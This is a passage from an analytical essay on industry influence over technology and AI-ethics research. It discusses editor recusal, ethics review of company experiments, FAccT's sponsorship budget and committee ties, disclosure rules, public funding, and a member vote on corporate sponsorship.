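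Editors could also recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' sample, 35% of the papers with academic editors went to an editor with an industry tie recent enough to call for disclosure, and none of the published papers mentioned the tie. Of the papers that editors with industry ties handled, 11% had an author who had recently written a paper with the editor. The team found no such case among editors without industry ties. The 11% is probably only about six papers, so the difference may be smaller in a larger sample, but journals already expect editors to hand a recent coauthor's paper to someone else.

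If a strict rule had made editors with ties give up all of those papers, the remaining editors would have had about 50% more to handle. A narrower rule could cover only papers by recent co-authors and papers about a company that has supported the editor. The study didn't test whether editors with ties accept friendlier or weaker papers, so the case for recusal rests on the risk of favouritism, not on evidence that recusal improves decisions.

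### Ethics review for company experiments

University research on people normally needs approval from an ethics board, which weighs the risks to participants against the likely benefits. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, journals routinely waive this requirement for companies, even for experiments meant to change users' emotions or voting. Companies can therefore publish experiments that university researchers couldn't ethically run, and independent researchers can't repeat them.

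An ethics board protects participants, and it isn't designed to detect biased conclusions. Its main benefit for independence would come from a public register of the experiments it reviewed, like those medicine has for clinical trials. Outsiders could then see how many experiments a company never published, and how many remedies for hate speech it tried before one worked.

But a journal can impose the rule only on companies that want to publish in it. A company could avoid the board by keeping its experiments private, which might leave the public with less research than before. A law could cover private experiments too. The article concedes that forcing companies to release their results might discourage them from doing the research, but suggests at least requiring them to disclose what experiments they run.

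### What sponsors get at FAccT

FAccT's organizers have published unusually detailed information about the conference's funding and who runs it. Its sponsors in 2021 included DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several foundations. Young and colleagues argue that corporate sponsorship is only one of the industry's ties to the conference, because company employees also help organize it and companies hold receptions around it.

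They think that because of these ties, researchers who sign nondisclosure agreements to get inside companies leave things out of their papers, and people harmed by algorithms rarely get a prominent place in the conference programme. By their account, the conference's most successful event for activists was a 2020 fair of self-published magazines, held outside the main venue in a flower shop that Google's AI ethics team had rented.

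The silences are real, but Young and colleagues don't show that companies cause them. Most academic conferences have few activist speakers, including conferences that companies don't sponsor. Their claim that corporate capture has "foreclosed" the possibility of a conference that welcomes critics is too strong. FAccT published their article and, later, Vertesi and colleagues' paper on decoys. According to FAccT's list of organizers, the 2026 area chairs, who oversee the review of papers, included Krafft, Vertesi and Christo Wilson, the first author of the Pymetrics audit.

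FAccT's leaders commissioned a review of the money. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, printed the 2022 budget, which comes to this:

| Income | Amount | Spending | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company sponsors | $260,000 | Venue, streaming, online platform, event management and ACM's fee | $336,500 |
| Foundation sponsors | $105,000 | Travel, accessibility and diversity support, including a community keynote | $270,000 |
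| Registration fees | $187,000 | Catering and invited speakers | $180,000 |
| One-time gift from ACM, the society that runs the conference | $223,000 | | |

Barocas and Hildebrandt put the essential costs at $386,500, but the items they list add up to the $336,500 in the table. Registration fees therefore fell about $150,000 short, rather than the nearly $200,000 implied by the higher total. The fees covered just over half of FAccT's essential costs, whereas Thomas Dietterich had said that they covered the core costs of every conference he had helped to run. ACM's gift was enough to fill the gap in 2022, but it was due to run out the next year.

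The main protection is a pooled fund. Under FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy*, companies and foundations pay into the fund but have no say over how the organizers spend it, or over papers, speakers or prizes. For $75,000, a sponsor gets its logo on display, public thanks, eight free registrations and the contact details of attendees who agree to share them. CHI, the larger conference on people and computers, was more generous to sponsors. Princeton CITP counted 34 benefits for companies that gave CHI at least $50,000 in 2021.

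Pooling sponsors' money prevents a company from paying only for the speakers it likes, but the organizers still know who gave the money and may need it again next year. The contact list also still helps sponsors recruit. Barocas and Hildebrandt suggested giving universities, governments and civil society groups a similar list, an inexpensive way to keep companies from having an advantage in hiring.

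### Votes and seats

FAccT can also reject a sponsor. If two members of its Steering Committee object, the whole committee votes. In 2022 it rejected Google and Meta but accepted $75,000 from DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google. Barocas and Hildebrandt feared that such votes would punish whichever companies had recently been in the news. They nevertheless advised against detailed criteria for choosing sponsors, partly because a company that met them could present its sponsorship as proof of good behaviour.

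The amount a company gave was also a poor guide to how many Steering Committee members had ties to it. Microsoft gave $5,000 that year, less than any other sponsor, but seven of the 72 Steering Committee members in the 2023 review had ties to Microsoft, more than to any other company. Barocas was one of the seven, and the review acknowledges the conflict.

Members of the smaller Executive Committee had disclosed three years of funding. They stated in FAccT (2022) that they acted as individuals and had received no instructions from employers or funders. This is good evidence that nobody gave them orders, but employees often know what their employer would dislike without being told.

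The review's 22 recommendations included a limit of two Steering Committee members from any organization and a ban on voting about one's own employer, funder or their direct competitors. The review also proposed a 20% cap on any sponsor's share of the sponsorship money. This cap would have changed little in 2022, when the four largest sponsors gave 20.5% each.

FAccT's sponsorship policy now includes the recommended disclaimer that taking an organization's money doesn't mean endorsing it. The organizers also promise to show attendees the budget. But the policy doesn't limit any one sponsor's share of the funding or require committee members to abstain when their employer is the sponsor.

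In 2026, one of the four programme chairs and eight of the roughly 125 area chairs worked for Google. Nearly a fifth of all area chairs worked for technology companies. Both sponsorship chairs, whose independence matters most for decisions about money, worked at universities. One of them, Orestis Papakyriakopoulos, had been at Sony AI in 2023, so a list of current employers wouldn't show every recent tie.

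The rules for authors have also changed. FAccT required a basic funding statement from 2022. In 2023 it asked authors whose papers were accepted to explain each funder's role in the design, data, analysis and writing. The latest guide for authors, FAccT (2026), requires a statement about the use of generative AI, even to correct grammar, but lists competing interests among the statements that authors "may" include. Unless the instructions for accepted papers add a requirement, authors will not have to disclose that a company paid for their study.

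Reviewers still don't see funding statements, because these could reveal who wrote the paper. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, describes the same practice in its *Funding Transparency Statement*. A conference could instead ask authors whether the product's maker paid for or helped write the evaluation, and show reviewers the answer. Reviewers of the Pymetrics audit would then have known that the company was involved without being told the academics' names.

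### Public money and its politics

A researcher with secure public funding has less reason to please a company, but such funding is scarce. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* compares the $43.8 billion that Meta spent on research and development in 2024 with the $267 million in US federal grants for research on misinformation and disinformation over the four years of the Biden administration. Most of Meta's money goes into building products, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But if Meta spent only 1% of that budget on studying how its products affect people, that would still be more than six times the average annual amount of those grants.

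Governments also have a stake in what researchers find. When a reader of the Princeton post asked whether politicians would be better funders than companies, Dietterich replied that peer review kept the US National Science Foundation "fairly well insulated" from politics. Later cuts to American research on misinformation show that this protection has limits, so a researcher who depends entirely on one government is in much the same position as one who depends entirely on Google.

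Public grants that reward past output can also reinforce industrial selection. To avoid this, agencies could reserve some money for researchers without industry ties, or hold a lottery among sound proposals. The computer models offer some support for a lottery, since random funding in them usually led scientists to the right answer. Neither measure would give researchers access to a company's internal data.

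### Institutions that refuse

Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute exists to do research free from the influence of large technology companies. Big American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, paid for its launch in 2021. Gebru told Satyanarayana that small organizations can do a lot with little money. One example was Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which builds tools to revive a language and runs them on its own computers instead of renting from Google or Amazon. This shows that a small group can manage without a company's computing power, but leaves open whether it can do so without the company's data.

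The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose members refuse money from technology companies, asks for donations in its October 2026 announcement but doesn't name its current donors. Readers need to know who funds the coalition, just as they do with a university laboratory, because both have to keep their funders happy.

Foundations can have close ties to the industry. Barocas and Hildebrandt point out that many get their money from fortunes made in technology, that the donors may sit on their boards, and that foundations often invest in the companies a conference is trying to avoid. Pierre Omidyar, who started eBay, and his wife Pam founded Luminate, which gave $75,000 of the $105,000 that FAccT received from foundations in 2022. A foundation can still be a better sponsor than a company because it doesn't sell the product under study, but it chooses which problems to fund without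 needing a public body's approval.

### The case against refusal

Refusing company support can make research worse. Only Meta could have changed the feeds of thousands of users for the 2020 election study, so academics who rejected every partnership could not have run that experiment. Barocas and Hildebrandt say that sponsors may take more interest in research at conferences they support, and they compare sponsorship to a tax on the companies that contribute most to the problems FAccT studies. If those companies don't sponsor the conference, someone else has to fund it.

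Refusing company money also leaves industrial selection in place. A company that supports only researchers whose methods suit it wasn't going to fund its harshest critics anyway, so their refusal doesn't change whom it funds. Refusal protects the critics' judgement and makes them easier to trust, which are good reasons to do it, but it doesn't correct the balance of the field.

Cutting ties with technology companies hurts some people more than others. A tenured professor who gives up a Google grant keeps a salary, but a doctoral student may lose an internship that leads to a job. One commenter on the Princeton post noted that most people with doctorates in computer science don't get academic jobs, so students value the chance to meet employers at conferences. In 2022, company sponsorship of FAccT nearly equaled the $270,000 the conference spent on travel, accessibility and diversity support.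 Foundations might replace such sponsorship, but Barocas and Hildebrandt warn that this could take money from civil society groups, which can't turn to companies as easily.

FAccT's community is divided about all this. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, let members write short statements about the conference's future and vote on them online. The results included:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
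|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT should not accept sponsorship from big corporations | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| It should take only the industry money it needs to operate | 38% | 28% | 35% |
| It should cut its reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% | 25% |

At FAccT's 2025 town hall, a speaker who raised concerns about corporate funding had received a standing ovation. The vote suggests that agreement was narrower than the applause made it seem. But only 128 people took part, equal to about 6.5% of the members of FAccT's main online channel, and people could have voted twice from different devices. The two sides on corporate sponsorship were at most about a dozen votes apart, so the result doesn't show which has a majority. The opposition to cutting attendees' support is much clearer. Dudy and colleagues also disclose that Google provided computing resources for their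 work.

Barocas and Hildebrandt planned for registration fees to pay for the essentials and sponsors to pay for everything else, which would let FAccT survive if every sponsor left. But they counted travel grants among the extras, so the attendees with the least money would depend most on the companies. The conference could treat those grants as essential too and decide in advance that its first cut would be catering, which cost $130,000 in 2022.
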